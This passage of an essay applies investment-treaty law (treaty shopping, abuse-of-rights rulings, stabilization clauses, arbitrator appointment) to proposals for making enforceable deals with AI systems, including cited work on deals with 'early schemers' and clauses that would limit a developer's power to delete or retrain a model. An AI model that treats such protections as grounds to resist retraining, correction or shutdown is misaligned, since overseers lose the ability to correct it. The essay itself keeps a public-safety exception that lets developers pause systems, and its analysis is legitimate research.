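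The court distinguished this case from commercial arbitration, where arbitrators routinely apply EU law. Commercial arbitration comes from the parties' own agreement, it reasoned, whereas here two states had used a treaty to remove disputes from their courts. A state-backed tribunal for AI parties could face the court's objection to treaty arbitration in Europe if it had to interpret EU law.

In *Komstroy* (2021) the court extended the rule to claims by EU investors against EU states under the Energy Charter Treaty. The case concerned a Ukrainian company's claim against Moldova. Neither was in the EU, and the case reached the court only because the arbitration had its seat in Paris.

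A survival clause helps little against such a ruling, because it extends an offer after termination and the court had found the offer incompatible from the start. The result depends on which country's courts the investor turns to next. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The Solicitor General Opposes Cert in Spain v. Blasket* notes that courts in several EU states have set aside or refused to enforce these awards, while courts in Britain, Australia and Singapore have enforced them, including some against Spain.

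In 2020, 23 EU states agreed to end roughly 130 investment treaties among themselves and to cancel the survival clauses, which keep a treaty's protections in force after it ends. A survival clause stops either state from escaping its obligations alone, but the two states can remove it together. Investors cannot block this because they are not parties to the treaty. An AI protected by a treaty between two human governments would be in the same position, and both governments might come to regret the promise for the same reason.

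### Whether treaties attract investment

If investors value these promises, countries that sign treaties should receive more investment. Some early studies found very large effects. In *Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Increase Foreign Direct Investment to Developing Countries?*, Eric Neumayer and Laura Spess (2005) estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in a country's treaty count raised foreign investment by 44 to 93 percent.

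Later work casts doubt on figures of that size. Governments often sign treaties when investment is already growing, or as part of wider economic reforms, so the treaty may get credit for investment it did not cause. Emma Aisbett (2009) found that the strong correlation did not hold once she accounted for which countries chose to sign. Schultz and Dupont point to a meta-analysis by Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki (2021) that combined 2,107 estimates from 74 studies and found an average effect so small that it could be treated as negligible or zero.

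Jason Yackee (2010), another of the skeptics whom Schultz and Dupont cite, surveyed in-house lawyers at large American corporations and found that they did not think treaties played a major role in investment decisions. Political risk insurers mostly ignored treaties too.

The pooled result does not prove that treaties do nothing. Many studies count treaties without checking whether each one contains a usable offer to arbitrate. They also tend to classify investment by the country it comes from directly, although a company can route its money through a Dutch holding company to gain a treaty's protection. Some investors counted as having no treaty are therefore protected by one, which pushes the measured effect toward zero. The average also combines investments that are hard to move, such as mines, with those that can move abroad if the government turns hostile, such as call centers.

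The mine example from earlier shows how an effect could be real but hard to detect. That company builds if its chance of collecting compensation is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. If a treaty raises the chance from 10 percent to 30 percent, the company still doesn't build. If the chance was already 50 percent and the treaty raises it to 80 percent, the company would have built anyway, so the host state takes on a liability and gets no extra investment. A treaty changes the decision only for companies whose chance it raises from below the threshold to above it, and there may be too few of them to show up in national figures.

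## Qualifying as a claimant through nationality, companies or proxies

A state's offer to arbitrate in an investment treaty covers only investors from the other member state. Investors from elsewhere need to acquire that state's nationality, which a company can do by registering a subsidiary there. Tribunals have spent two decades deciding how much of this to allow. Their decisions are also relevant to proposals for a person or company to hold rights on behalf of an AI system.

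### Nationality tests

Article 25(2)(a) of the ICSID Convention requires an individual claimant to be a national of another member state both on the day the two sides have consented to arbitration and on the day ICSID registers the case. Anyone who also holds the host state's nationality on either date cannot claim. Outside ICSID, the rules depend on the treaty. The banker Sergei Pugachev, a Russian who had become a French citizen, sued Russia under its treaty with France. A *Dissenting Opinion* in the case recounts that the majority declined jurisdiction because he was not yet French when he made his investments.

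Article 25(2)(b) requires a company to have the nationality of another member state on the date of consent, but it contains no test for nationality. Tribunals normally look at where the company is incorporated or has its head office.

Host states often require foreign investors to operate through a local company, which counts as a national of the host state and so normally cannot sue that state at ICSID. The second half of Article 25(2)(b) of the ICSID Convention lets the parties agree to treat such a company as foreign "because of foreign control". Some treaties contain this agreement in advance. Britain's treaty with Egypt, for example, treats an Egyptian company as British if British investors owned most of its shares before the dispute arose.

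Treaties also define who counts as an investor and what counts as an investment. Under the treaty between Ukraine and Lithuania, quoted in ICSID's *Tokios Tokelės v. Ukraine* (2004), investors are citizens of either state and "any entity established" in either state under that state's laws. An investment is "every kind of asset" invested in accordance with the host state's laws, including property, shares and claims to money. Following *Salini v. Morocco* (2001), many ICSID tribunals also look for a contribution of resources, some duration and some risk, so a one-off sale of goods usually doesn't qualify.

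### A chain of companies

Suppose a Canadian company owns a mine through a Dutch holding company, which owns a British company, which owns the local company that holds the mining license. The host state has treaties with the Netherlands and Britain but not with Canada. Both treaties define a company's nationality by where it is incorporated, and the British treaty also has a foreign-control rule like the one in Britain's treaty with Egypt.

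| Company | Treaty it can use | Loss it can claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian parent | None | None | Canada has no treaty with the host state |
| Dutch holding company | Dutch | Fall in value of its indirect stake | The treaty must cover indirect ownership |
| British company | British | Fall in value of its shares | The treaty may let the host state refuse shell companies |
| Local mining company | British | The license and lost income | The British company must own a majority before the dispute |

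If the host state breaks its tax promise and the mine loses 70 in value, three companies could each claim for the same 70. Tribunals try to avoid compensating the same loss twice, but separate tribunals can reach opposite results in the same dispute. Ronald Lauder, an American businessman, and a Dutch company he controlled each brought a claim against the Czech Republic over a television station. In September 2001 the tribunal hearing Lauder's claim awarded him nothing. Ten days later the other tribunal ruled for the Dutch company, which eventually won about $270 million plus interest.

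The parent can add the Dutch company without moving the mine or its managers, but it has to do so before the state adopts the measure in dispute, because a tribunal can hear a treaty claim only if the claimant owned the investment by then.

### Ukrainian owners of a Lithuanian company

Ukrainians owned 99 percent of Tokios Tokelės, a publishing and printing company founded in Vilnius in 1989. In 1994 the company set up a Ukrainian subsidiary with an initial investment of $170,000. Tokios Tokelės alleged that Ukrainian authorities had frozen the subsidiary's assets and subjected it to invasive tax investigations because the parent had published a book favorable to Yulia Tymoshenko, an opposition politician. The subsidiary had to drop out as a claimant because Ukraine and Lithuania had no agreement to treat it as Lithuanian. Ukraine argued that the parent's claim should fail too, because Ukrainians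 were using the company to sue their own government.

Two of the three arbitrators let the parent's claim proceed in 2004. The treaty required only that the company be established in Lithuania under Lithuanian law, and they refused to add an ownership test that the two states had left out. The majority would have looked past the company to its owners in a case of fraud or evasion of legal duties. But the founders had set up the company six years before the treaty came into force, so they could not have created it to gain access to ICSID. The majority also held that it did not matter whether the money had originally come from Ukraine.

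Prosper Weil, the presiding arbitrator, disagreed. In ICSID's *Dissenting Opinion*, he accepted that the company had done nothing improper, but argued that the convention exists to encourage cross-border investment, so a dispute between Ukraine and a Ukrainian-owned company belonged in Ukraine's courts. He wrote that two states can use a treaty to narrow ICSID's jurisdiction but not to extend it beyond the convention's limits, and warned that the majority's approach might endanger ICSID's future.

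The rule for individual claimants gives Weil's argument some force. A Ukrainian who also held a Lithuanian passport could not have sued Ukraine at ICSID in their own name, but on the majority's reading could have done so through a Lithuanian company. The majority replied that the convention mentions foreign control only to admit more companies, and that its drafters left states free to define corporate nationality. The majority's reading of the text seems right, though it is hard to believe that the drafters wanted this result.

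### When planning becomes abuse

Unlike Tokios Tokelės, Philip Morris had reorganized itself to gain treaty protection. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (PCA), which administers many cases outside ICSID, handled its case against Australia. In PCA's *Award on Jurisdiction and Admissibility* (2015), the tribunal reviewed the earlier decisions, which agreed that an investor may restructure to gain a treaty's protection against future disputes.

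Mobil did this in Venezuela in 2005 and 2006, when it put its oil investments there under a new Dutch holding company. Venezuela nationalized the investments in 2007. In 2010 the tribunal agreed to hear the nationalization claim, but not claims over royalty and tax increases that were already in dispute when Mobil restructured.

*Phoenix Action v. Czech Republic* was a clearer case of abuse. Phoenix was an Israeli company owned by a Czech businessman who had moved to Israel. In 2002 it bought two Czech companies from his family when the companies were already in dispute with the Czech authorities. *Tribunal disqualifies "abusive" claim by Phoenix Action against the Czech Republic* (Vis-Dunbar, 2009) reports that the tribunal found the purchase was only a pretext for using Israel's treaty. The tribunal ordered Phoenix to pay the full cost of the arbitration, including the Czech Republic's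 legal costs.

In *Pac Rim v. El Salvador*, a harder case, a Canadian gold miner's subsidiary, Pac Rim Cayman, moved its registration from the Cayman Islands to Nevada in December 2007. The move brought it under CAFTA, a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. El Salvador was by then three years past the legal deadline for deciding on an environmental permit. Three months after the move, press reports quoted El Salvador's president as opposing new mining permits. The tribunal held that restructuring ordinarily becomes abusive once the investor can foresee a specific dispute as "a very high probability and not merely as a possible controversy". It found that abuse had not been proven, partly because El Salvador was still discussing the permits with the company after the move.

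Philip Morris challenged Australia's law requiring plain packaging for cigarettes. Its Hong Kong subsidiary, Philip Morris Asia, acquired the Australian business and then sued under Hong Kong's treaty with Australia.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 29, 2010 | Australia's government announces plain packaging |
| September 3, 2010 | Philip Morris decides to restructure |
| February 23, 2011 | The Hong Kong company completes the acquisition |
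| November 21, 2011 | The law is enacted, and the Hong Kong company files its claim |

The tribunal rejected the claim as an abuse of rights, because Philip Morris had restructured to gain treaty protection when the dispute was already foreseeable. It did not reject the claim as too late, since the Hong Kong company already owned the business nine months before the law passed. PCA gives the test for abuse as whether there was "a reasonable prospect" that a measure which might lead to a treaty claim would materialize. This is a lower bar than Pac Rim's "very high probability", and the state does not have to prove bad faith.

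Philip Morris argued that the law had been far from certain to pass, since Australia had changed prime ministers and then had a minority government. The tribunal answered that accepting this would create different rules for majority and minority governments. It also said that a restructuring with an independent business justification would not normally be abusive. But the company did not have the executives who had made the decision testify, and it produced no internal documents that adequately explained a business case. The tribunal concluded that the treaty claim was the main and perhaps only reason for the restructuring.

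*Philip Morris Asia Ltd. v. Australia* (2017), a case note in the *Nordic Journal of International Law*, treats the definition of abuse of rights and its relationship to foreseeability as questions that still perplex lawyers. The test also affects only companies that restructure late. A company that invests through the Netherlands from the start gets the protection of the Dutch treaty without any inquiry into its motives, but one that reorganizes after a minister's speech has made a dispute foreseeable may lose its entire claim.

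### Denial-of-benefits clauses

States can exclude shell companies when they draft a treaty. A denial-of-benefits clause typically lets the host state refuse protection to a company if investors from a third country own or control it and it has no substantial business activities in the state where it is registered. Some clauses, including the one in the US–Argentina treaty, also cover companies controlled by the host state's own nationals. Ukraine could have used a clause like that against Tokios Tokelės if the company's business in Lithuania had been insubstantial.

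Pac Rim survived the abuse objection but lost its CAFTA claims under such a clause. The claimant, a Nevada company, had no employees, office or bank account, and did little except hold shares in the Salvadoran subsidiaries. Other companies in the group did real business in Nevada, but the tribunal counted only the claimant's own activities. The parent company was Canadian, and Canada was not a party to CAFTA. Many of the parent's shareholders had American postal addresses, but this did not make them American nationals.

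El Salvador invoked the clause in 2010, more than a year after the company filed its claim. The United States and Costa Rica supported its right to do so, since a government cannot keep track of who owns every foreign company, and the tribunal agreed. But several tribunals under the Energy Charter Treaty have held that a denial applies only from the date the state makes it, which makes the clause nearly useless against a claim already filed.

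Pac Rim lost under CAFTA, but its case continued because El Salvador's domestic investment law contained its own offer to arbitrate. IISD concludes that such laws increase a country's risk of being sued. El Salvador won on the merits in 2016, seven years after the company filed.

### Arguments over treaty shopping

Investors defend the practice as ordinary planning, like choosing a country for its tax rules. A test based on incorporation is also predictable, because an investor can check a company register before spending any money. A test of ultimate ownership would be hard to apply to a listed company whose shareholders live in 50 countries and change every day. A host state that wants capital may also be willing to protect more of it than the treaty was meant to cover.

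These arrangements hurt host states that agreed to protect investors from one country and end up protecting investors from any country. In the mine example, the Canadian company benefits from the Dutch treaty even though Canada has promised nothing to the host state's investors. Local businesses end up at a disadvantage, even to local rivals that set up a parent company abroad. A host state also achieves less by ending one treaty if investors can switch to another.

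*Jurisdiction Up First In $1B Ukraine Bank Nationalization Case* (Simson, 2025) reports that a Luxembourg banking group with ties to a Russian oligarch is claiming more than $1 billion from Ukraine for nationalizing a bank. In June 2025 the tribunal decided to rule on jurisdiction before considering damages. Ukrainian taxpayers may well ask why a treaty with Luxembourg should cover the claim, even if it legally does.

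The objections are strongest against old treaties that states signed before they understood how companies would use them. A state negotiating today can include a denial-of-benefits clause, and if it leaves one out, tribunals have good reason to apply the treaty as written.

### Proxies for an AI party

An AI system cannot hold a legal claim, so someone else has to hold it. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Cleo Nardo (2025) suggests using named people whom the AI trusts, and credits the core idea to a discussion with Gabriel Weil, a law professor. The developer signs a separate contract with each person. The person agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the developer, an obligation that helps make the contract binding. In return, the developer agrees to pay the person if it can verify that the AI behaved safely and would spend the money acceptably. Each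 person then promises the AI to spend the money as it asks, though no court would enforce that promise.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris (2025), proposes a foundation instead. The developer would donate money earmarked for a particular AI system, and trustees would decide with that system how to use it. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. Stastny and colleagues think it may be hard to legally bind trustees to serve an AI's interests, so they also want to choose trustees who care about the task.

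| Who holds the right | What the AI must trust courts to do | Which people it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The AI itself, as Salib and Goldstein propose | Enforce an AI's rights against humans | No one in particular |
| A foundation | Enforce the donation and hold trustees to an unusual purpose | The trustees |
| Named people | Enforce an ordinary contract between a developer and a person | People with no legal duty to the AI |

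Nardo ranks the three in this order. Each relies less than the one before on courts deciding novel cases in an AI's favor, and more on particular people keeping their word. Nardo expects most of the credibility to come from those people rather than from any legal mechanism, and would let the AI systems say which arrangement they find most convincing.

Relying on people is also risky because the money legally belongs to the named person, whose creditors or heirs could take it. The developer and that person could agree to cancel their contract, much as EU states agreed to cancel the survival clauses in their treaties, and the AI could not object. Splitting the money among several equally reliable people does not increase the amount the AI can expect to receive. If each person keeps their word with probability 0.8, the expected amount is 80 percent of the money whether the AI relies on one person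 or ten. Splitting it among ten people who act independently makes a total loss very unlikely, but a law that voided all ten contracts would still cause one.

A foundation could keep the money out of reach of its trustees' personal creditors. In a comment on Nardo's post, Shlegeris suggested that the United States may not be the best place to set one up and that someone should be able to sue trustees who betray their mission. In the Cayman Islands, for example, a trust can already serve a purpose instead of a person, and a named enforcer can take the trustees to court.

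Under all of these arrangements, the developer still controls much of what the AI sees and could fake the contract. Nardo concedes having no clever solution to this. A video call is harder to fake than an email, but an AI with richer access to the outside world is also harder to monitor.

### A proxy as a treaty investor

Suppose a developer in country A endows a foundation in country B. The foundation buys servers in country A, rents out part of their capacity and uses the rest to run an AI system. Country A's government then seizes the servers. If the two countries had a treaty like the one between Ukraine and Lithuania, the foundation could probably bring a claim today, because it is an entity established in country B and servers are a kind of asset. On the *Tokios* majority's reasoning, it would not matter that the money came from country A, though Prosper Weil would have called the dispute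 domestic.

The rental business matters because the *Tokios* majority understood investing as spending money or effort in the expectation of a return. A foundation that kept servers only to preserve an AI system might not qualify. The proxy would need a right under its own contract, with an arbitration clause, to bring a claim against a developer that broke its promise. Unlike the AI, the proxy has the legal capacity to sign such a clause.

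Country A could also block this route in advance by banning people from holding property for AI systems. If the ban came before the foundation bought the servers, the investment would not be "in accordance with the laws" of the host state. If the government had only announced the ban, the *Philip Morris* test might defeat a claim by a foundation set up in response. A proxy created after the seizure would be even less likely to succeed. When the Canadian funeral company Loewen went bankrupt during its case against the United States, it assigned its claim to a new Canadian company that owned nothing else and had an American parent. The tribunal dismissed the case because the claim had not stayed under Canadian ownership.

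A denial-of-benefits clause would require the foundation to have real activities in country B, unless its controllers came from there. A foundation has no shareholders, so a tribunal would probably look at who appoints and directs the trustees. Trustees from country B would help, but if the developer in country A could replace them, country A could argue that its own nationals controlled the foundation. The AI system's influence is harder to classify, because the clauses refer to control by nationals and an AI system has no nationality.

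Some tribunals have gone further and asked who really benefits from the investment. In 2015, an annulment committee cut Occidental's award against Ecuador because Occidental had passed the benefit of 40 percent of its oil contract to a Chinese-owned company. The committee held that Occidental could not recover for that share, since the treaty between the United States and Ecuador did not protect the Chinese-owned company.

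Under that test, giving an AI stronger legal rights against its proxy may weaken the proxy's treaty claim against the state. A foundation with an enforceable duty to use its assets for an AI might have no protected interest of its own, and the AI would not qualify as an investor either. If the tribunal attributed the benefit to the developer that owns the AI, the dispute would become a domestic one between the developer and its own government. A named person who had made only an unenforceable promise to use the assets for the AI would still be their full owner in law, and could claim under a treaty if he or she had the right nationality and a qualifying investment. No tribunal has ruled on such a case.

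## Protecting the bargain against changes in the law

An investor that qualifies to bring a claim must still show that the state broke a promise. Raising a tax is normally lawful, so a mining company that wants protection against tax increases negotiates a stabilization clause, a contract term that shields the investor from later changes in the host state's law or compensates for them.

### Freezing and equilibrium clauses

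A freezing clause keeps the contract under the law in force when it was signed. If the legislature later raises a tax, the project keeps paying the old rate. An economic-equilibrium clause lets the new law apply, but the state must restore the investor's financial position by paying compensation, cutting another charge or extending the license. Some equilibrium clauses only oblige the state to negotiate, which leaves open what happens if the talks fail.

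Suppose a mine makes a yearly profit of 100 before tax, and the state raises the tax from 25 to 40 percent. In a separate case, the tax stays at 25 percent, but a new safety law requires ventilation that costs the mine 10 a year. The table shows what the company keeps, then what the state receives.

| Clause | After the tax rise | After the safety law | Does the safety law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
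| None | 60, 40 | 67.5, 22.5 | Yes |
| Freezing | 75, 25 | 75, 25 | No |
| Economic equilibrium | 75, 25 | 75, 15 | Yes |

After the tax rise, the two clauses divide the money identically, because under the equilibrium clause the state collects 40 and gives back 15. (If it also taxes the compensation at 40 percent, it has to pay 25 to leave the company with 15.) After the safety law, the miners go without ventilation under the freezing clause but get it under the equilibrium clause, where the state bears the whole cost through 2.5 in lost tax and 7.5 in compensation.

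A state short of cash might prefer to extend the license. If the license has ten years left and the company discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the company needs more than five extra years of mining to make up for the tax rise, assuming the ore lasts.

Andrea Shemberg (2008) studied 88 contracts and model contracts for the World Bank's private lending arm and the UN's special representative on business and human rights. Contracts from developing countries were much more likely than those from OECD countries to exempt investors from new social and environmental laws or compensate them.

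### Sovereign power as a defense

States have argued that no contract can limit their power to legislate. Libya's dispute with Texaco and its partner concerned fourteen concessions concluded between 1955 and 1968, according to Trans-Lex, a database of transnational commercial law. The concessions allowed changes to the companies' rights only by mutual consent. The arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, held in 1977 that a state exercises its sovereignty when it makes a binding promise, so it cannot cite sovereignty to justify breaking one. He ordered Libya to restore the concessions, but Libya instead settled by delivering oil worth $152 million. Arbitrators in two similar cases, brought by BP and the American company LIAMCO, awarded only damages.

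In 1974 the Republic of the Congo bought half of the Italian company AGIP's local oil business and promised not to change that business's legal status. It nationalized the business the next year. The ICSID tribunal in *AGIP v. Congo* (1979) reasoned that Congo kept its full power to legislate for anyone it had not made such a promise to, but that it could not rely on the new law against AGIP and owed damages.

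*Kuwait v. Aminoil* (1982) gave states more freedom to nationalize. Aminoil was an American company that produced only about 2.5 percent of Kuwait's oil in 1972, according to Trans-Lex's *Ad-Hoc-Award, Kuwait v. The American Independent Oil Company (AMINOIL)*. Its 60-year concession, granted in 1948, barred the ruler from annulling it by legislation or "any other act whatever". Kuwait nationalized the company's business in 1977. The majority held that a promise never to nationalize is so serious that a state must make it expressly, and probably only for a limited period. Kuwait still owed about $180 million in compensation, including interest. Gerald Fitzmaurice, the third arbitrator, thought the concession's wording already covered nationalization, which is the more natural reading.

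None of these tribunals treated the clause as void, and every investor received money or oil instead of its concession. In practice, even a freezing clause mostly determines what the state must pay.

Peru's recent mining cases have depended on what a stability clause covers. The company that runs the Cerro Verde copper mine, in which the American company Freeport-McMoRan holds a majority, signed a stability agreement in 1998. At the time, the mine extracted its copper by leaching, which dissolves the metal out of the ore. The company later invested $850 million in a concentrator, a plant that processes a different type of ore, and Peru charged royalties and taxes on the plant's output. In *Freeport-McMoran Inc. v. Republic of Peru* (2024), an ICSID tribunal found that the agreement protected only the leaching project. The mining ministry had written in 2003 that the fixed tax regime applied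 to that project "and not to the company".

The mine's managers had seen the risk, and in a 2004 presentation they told the ministry they needed certainty before investing more than $800 million. When they asked an official whether to request confirmation in writing, she said "I think not". They invested anyway, and the tribunal treated their doubts as evidence against them.

The tribunal rejected all of Freeport's claims, according to Baker Botts (2024), the law firm that represented Peru. Freeport applied for partial annulment, but Mealey's *ICSID Committee Pauses Review Of Award Denying Peruvian Mining Claims* (2026) reports that the committee suspended the case until the tribunal rules on Peru's request to interpret the award. A Dutch company with a 21 percent stake in the mine filed its own claim over the royalties, according to UNCTAD's *SMM Cerro v. Peru*.

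Peru had lost an earlier case on a similar promise. In *Duke Energy v. Peru* (2008), which concerned a power company, the tribunal held that a promise of tax stability also protects against officials reinterpreting a law that has not changed. It awarded about $18 million.

### What a treaty adds without a clause

In most investment treaties, states promise "fair and equitable treatment", a term older treaties rarely define. Tribunals have read it as protecting an investor's legitimate expectations, meaning what the investor could reasonably rely on when it decided to invest. The investor usually has to show that it invested because of something the state said or did.

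Tribunals disagree about how explicit a state's assurances must be before a change in the law breaches the fair-treatment promise. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the tribunal awarded an American investor $133 million after Argentina, in a financial crisis, abandoned a legal regime that set gas tariffs in dollars. The tribunal in *Parkerings v. Lithuania* (2007) was stricter, holding that a state may change its laws and that an investor in a country going through rapid political change should have negotiated a stabilization clause if it wanted stability. *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016) likewise held that general legislation creates no expectation that it will stay the same. On the stricter view, a general tax rise from 25 to 40 percent does not breach the promise unless the state had given the mine a specific assurance. Many treaties also exclude most tax measures from the fair-treatment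 promise.

Investors still win some of these claims. Law360's *Split Tribunal Orders Colombia To Pay Investor $10M For Nickel Royalties Dispute* (2024) describes an award against Colombia for improperly assessing a British investor's royalties. In November 2026, another tribunal found that Peru had breached its treaty with Spain and ordered it to let the gas company Enagás send about $178 million in dividends abroad, according to The Corner's *ICSID rules in favor of Enagás in Peru*.

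Arato (2019), in *The Private Law Critique of International Investment Law*, objects that tribunals use treaties to add rigid implied terms to contracts, overriding what the parties chose. Suppose the mining company gave up a stabilization clause in return for a lower royalty. If a tribunal then finds the same protection in the treaty, the company keeps the lower royalty and gets the protection as well. A state that expects this will offer worse terms, even to investors who would rather take the risk and pay less.

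### Later voters and regulatory chill

A 30-year tax promise spans six or seven elections. Mehranvar and Brauch (2026), in *Beyond Boilerplate*, object that such contracts lock in terms across changes of government and shape the lives of communities that had no part in the negotiations. Governments also bind later voters when they issue 30-year bonds, but the sum owed is known. Nobody can estimate the consequences of a freezing clause, because nobody knows in 2026 what a safety law will need to cover in 2050. An equilibrium clause at least lets the later government pass the law if it can afford to.

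Regulatory chill occurs when a government drops, delays or weakens a measure because it expects an investor to bring a claim. Researchers have looked for it in several ways.

Case studies give the most vivid evidence that arbitration, or the threat of it, can weaken or delay regulation. Indonesia banned open-pit mining in protected forests in 1999, mining companies reportedly threatened arbitration, and in 2004 the government exempted 13 of them. New Zealand's government said in 2013 that it would wait for the legal challenges to Australia's plain packaging law before bringing its own into force, and its law took effect only in 2018. Both decisions may have had other causes. Indonesia also wanted the mines' jobs and revenue, and the challenges to Australia's law included a World Trade Organization case as well as Philip Morris's arbitration claim.

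Interviews give mixed evidence on whether investment treaties deter governments from regulating. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott (2016) spoke to Canadian officials, mostly in Ontario, who described screening proposed rules for trade and investment risks and sometimes changing them. Christine Côté (2014) found no observable deterrent effect on health, safety and environmental regulation, and that many regulators knew little about investment treaties. Carolina Moehlecke (2020) compared countries statistically and found that governments were less likely to adopt tobacco measures that investors were challenging elsewhere. Kyla Tienhaara and colleagues (2022) estimated that governments could face up to $340 billion in claims if they cancelled oil and gas projects to limit climate change, but that figure measures exposure to claims, not whether any government has backed down.

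There is stronger evidence that regulatory chill has delayed particular measures than that it has reduced regulation generally. Case studies probably miss many instances because officials have little reason to admit that a threat worked, but researchers who search for chill will also tend to select the cases that look like it. Most of this research concerns treaties. Chill from stabilization clauses is harder to study because many of the contracts are secret. A raw count of abandoned measures would be misleading, since some of them would have been the seizures and broken promises that the clauses are meant to deter.

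### Carve-outs for health, environment and human rights

Drafters of newer treaties have tried to separate the two. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement in force since 2018, lets a government refuse to arbitrate claims against tobacco control measures. Under the EU's agreement with Canada, a government does not breach its promise of fair treatment merely because a new law disappoints an investor's expectations. For contracts, UN principles published in 2011 recommend that stabilization clauses leave room for genuine, non-discriminatory laws that protect human rights.

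Mehranvar and Brauch would go much further and exclude generally applicable laws on the environment, health, taxation, labor and human rights from contract arbitration. This would prevent regulatory chill in these areas, but because the list includes taxation, it would also remove the mine's tax promise from neutral arbitration. They accept that investors may charge more for the added risk. They would prefer to leave such disputes to the host state's courts, where the company has least reason to expect protection once the mine is finished.

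A vague exception can also leave the state unprotected. In *Eco Oro v. Colombia* (2021), Colombia had banned mining in high-altitude wetlands, and its treaty with Canada contained an environmental exception. The tribunal's majority held that the exception allowed the ban but did not excuse Colombia from paying compensation. Canada had told the tribunal that the exception did excuse it. Eco Oro ultimately received nothing because it could not prove its loss.

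### Altering or deleting an AI party

A stabilization clause could fix the tax rate on an AI party's earnings or the property law that applies to its proxy. But an AI party would also need a kind of protection that investors have never needed, because its developer can delete it or retrain it until it no longer wants what the developer promised. When Libya took Texaco's oil fields, it had no comparable way to make the company stop wanting them back.

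Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The company could change this public policy, which also does not restrict retraining. An enforceable clause would first have to identify what it protects. It could identify the weights by a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The clause would also need to cover stored memories and standing instructions if the bargain depends on them. The Cerro Verde mining company lost its case because its agreement protected one project and not the whole company. It would be similarly unclear whether a promise to one version of a model covered its successors.

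*Aminoil* suggests that the agreement should expressly name the acts it forbids, including deletion, retraining and cutting off the computing power the system needs to use its rights. The Libyan concessions allowed changes by mutual consent, but consent means little if one side can train the other to agree. Any change should therefore require the consent of the unaltered system, with its proxy's agreement as a second check.

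The developer also needs to improve its models and stop dangerous ones. Because software can be copied, a workable clause could restrict far less than a freezing clause does:

| Act | Ordinary rule | Public-safety exception |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing or isolating the system | Allowed, but any promised computing time is still owed | Allowed at once, with no payment for the pause |
| Training a changed copy | Allowed if the original stays intact | Same |
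| Altering the only copy | Requires the consent of the system and its proxy | Allowed after storing the original |
| Deleting every copy | Forbidden | Allowed only if keeping the weights is itself dangerous |

The exception should let the developer pause the system on its own judgment, and no tribunal should be able to order the system back into operation while the danger is in dispute. A developer that had to pay for every precautionary shutdown might hesitate, and a delay like New Zealand's over cigarette packets would be intolerable with a dangerous AI system. But if the developer could also delete the system on its own judgment, it could collect the finished work and then use a false safety claim as a pretext for deletion. This would repeat the problem of the obsolescing bargain, and later compensation could not restore the deleted system.

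Someone independent of the developer, such as a safety regulator, must therefore approve any deletion, based on written evidence that secure storage would not contain the danger. If thieves were about to copy the weights, the developer might have to delete first and justify itself to the tribunal later. After *Eco Oro*, the exception should also specify whether the developer owes compensation for a justified deletion. A sensible rule would require the developer to pay the proxy whatever the system had already earned, unless the system caused the danger by breaking its side of the bargain.

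A developer's signature would not bind the state. Protecting the system from a government order to delete it would require a separate promise from the government, in a statute or treaty, and the government would insist on its own safety exception. If one of the government's own agencies decided when that exception applied, the promise would offer little protection. A government is unlikely to let foreign arbitrators delay an emergency order, but it might accept a duty to store the weights under seal until a tribunal had reviewed the order.

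## Choosing arbitrators and removing biased ones

Honest arbitrators can read the same clause differently, as they did in *Aminoil* and *Eco Oro*, so both sides care a lot about who decides their case. Most arbitration rules let each side choose one member of the tribunal, though some leading arbitrators think this is a mistake.

### Filling three seats

Suppose the mining company takes its broken tax promise to ICSID. Unless the parties have agreed on something else, each side names one arbitrator and the two sides try to agree on the third, who presides and has the deciding vote whenever the other two split. (Some parties leave that choice to the two arbitrators they have already named.)

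If the two sides cannot agree, ICSID can give them a shortlist from which each strikes the names it does not want, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. Once 90 days have passed since ICSID registered the case, either side can also ask the World Bank's president, who chairs ICSID's governing council, to fill any empty seat, so a state cannot stop a claim by refusing to name an arbitrator. The president must choose from a standing panel, to which each member state may name four people and the president ten. Under the UNCITRAL rules, an "appointing authority" fills empty seats. If the parties have not chosen that authority, the PCA's secretary-general designates it.

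Parties value the right to choose their arbitrators. The London Court of International Arbitration appoints every arbitrator unless the parties agree otherwise, and they usually do. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Call to Remove Unilateral Appointments*, the court selected only 197 of the 469 arbitrators appointed there in 2016. A party may want an arbitrator who understands its legal system, or may just want one who is likely to agree with its position.

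Party appointment gives arbitrators a reason to please the side that appointed them. They have no tenure, and ICSID cases have paid them about $200,000 each on average, according to earlier research cited in *Dissenting for career advancement* (Peinhardt and Miller, 2026). An investor may never bring another claim, but its law firm will, and *The Revolving Door in International Investment Arbitration* (Langford, Behn and Lie, 2017) calls lawyers "the key gatekeepers" to appointments. The main counterweight is that an arbitrator who hopes to preside over tribunals needs a reputation that both sides accept.

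### The case against party appointment

In *Are Unilateral Appointments Defensible?* (2009), a post on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, the prominent arbitrator Jan Paulsson argued that arbitration gets its legitimacy from arbitrators whom both sides trust, and that nobody trusts a stranger picked by the opponent. He wrote that a party that wants three arbitrators instead of one can have all three chosen jointly. If a party hopes that its own appointee will win over the presiding arbitrator, the opponent's appointee will be trying to do the same. After a 2–1 decision, the loser will tend to think that a bad arbitrator and a weak chair outvoted a good one.

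Paulsson proposed that the parties choose every arbitrator jointly or leave the choice to a neutral body. Failing that, he suggested hiding from arbitrators which side had appointed them, or making the parties choose from a vetted list. The Court of Arbitration for Sport keeps such a list, which had 267 names in 2008.

Opposing sides can often choose arbitrators jointly. The arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg wrote in a comment on the post that the Netherlands Arbitration Institute sends both sides the same list of names, at least nine for a three-member tribunal. Each side deletes the names it strongly objects to and ranks the rest, without seeing the other's answers. The two sides' preferences coincided in 70 to 80 percent of cases.

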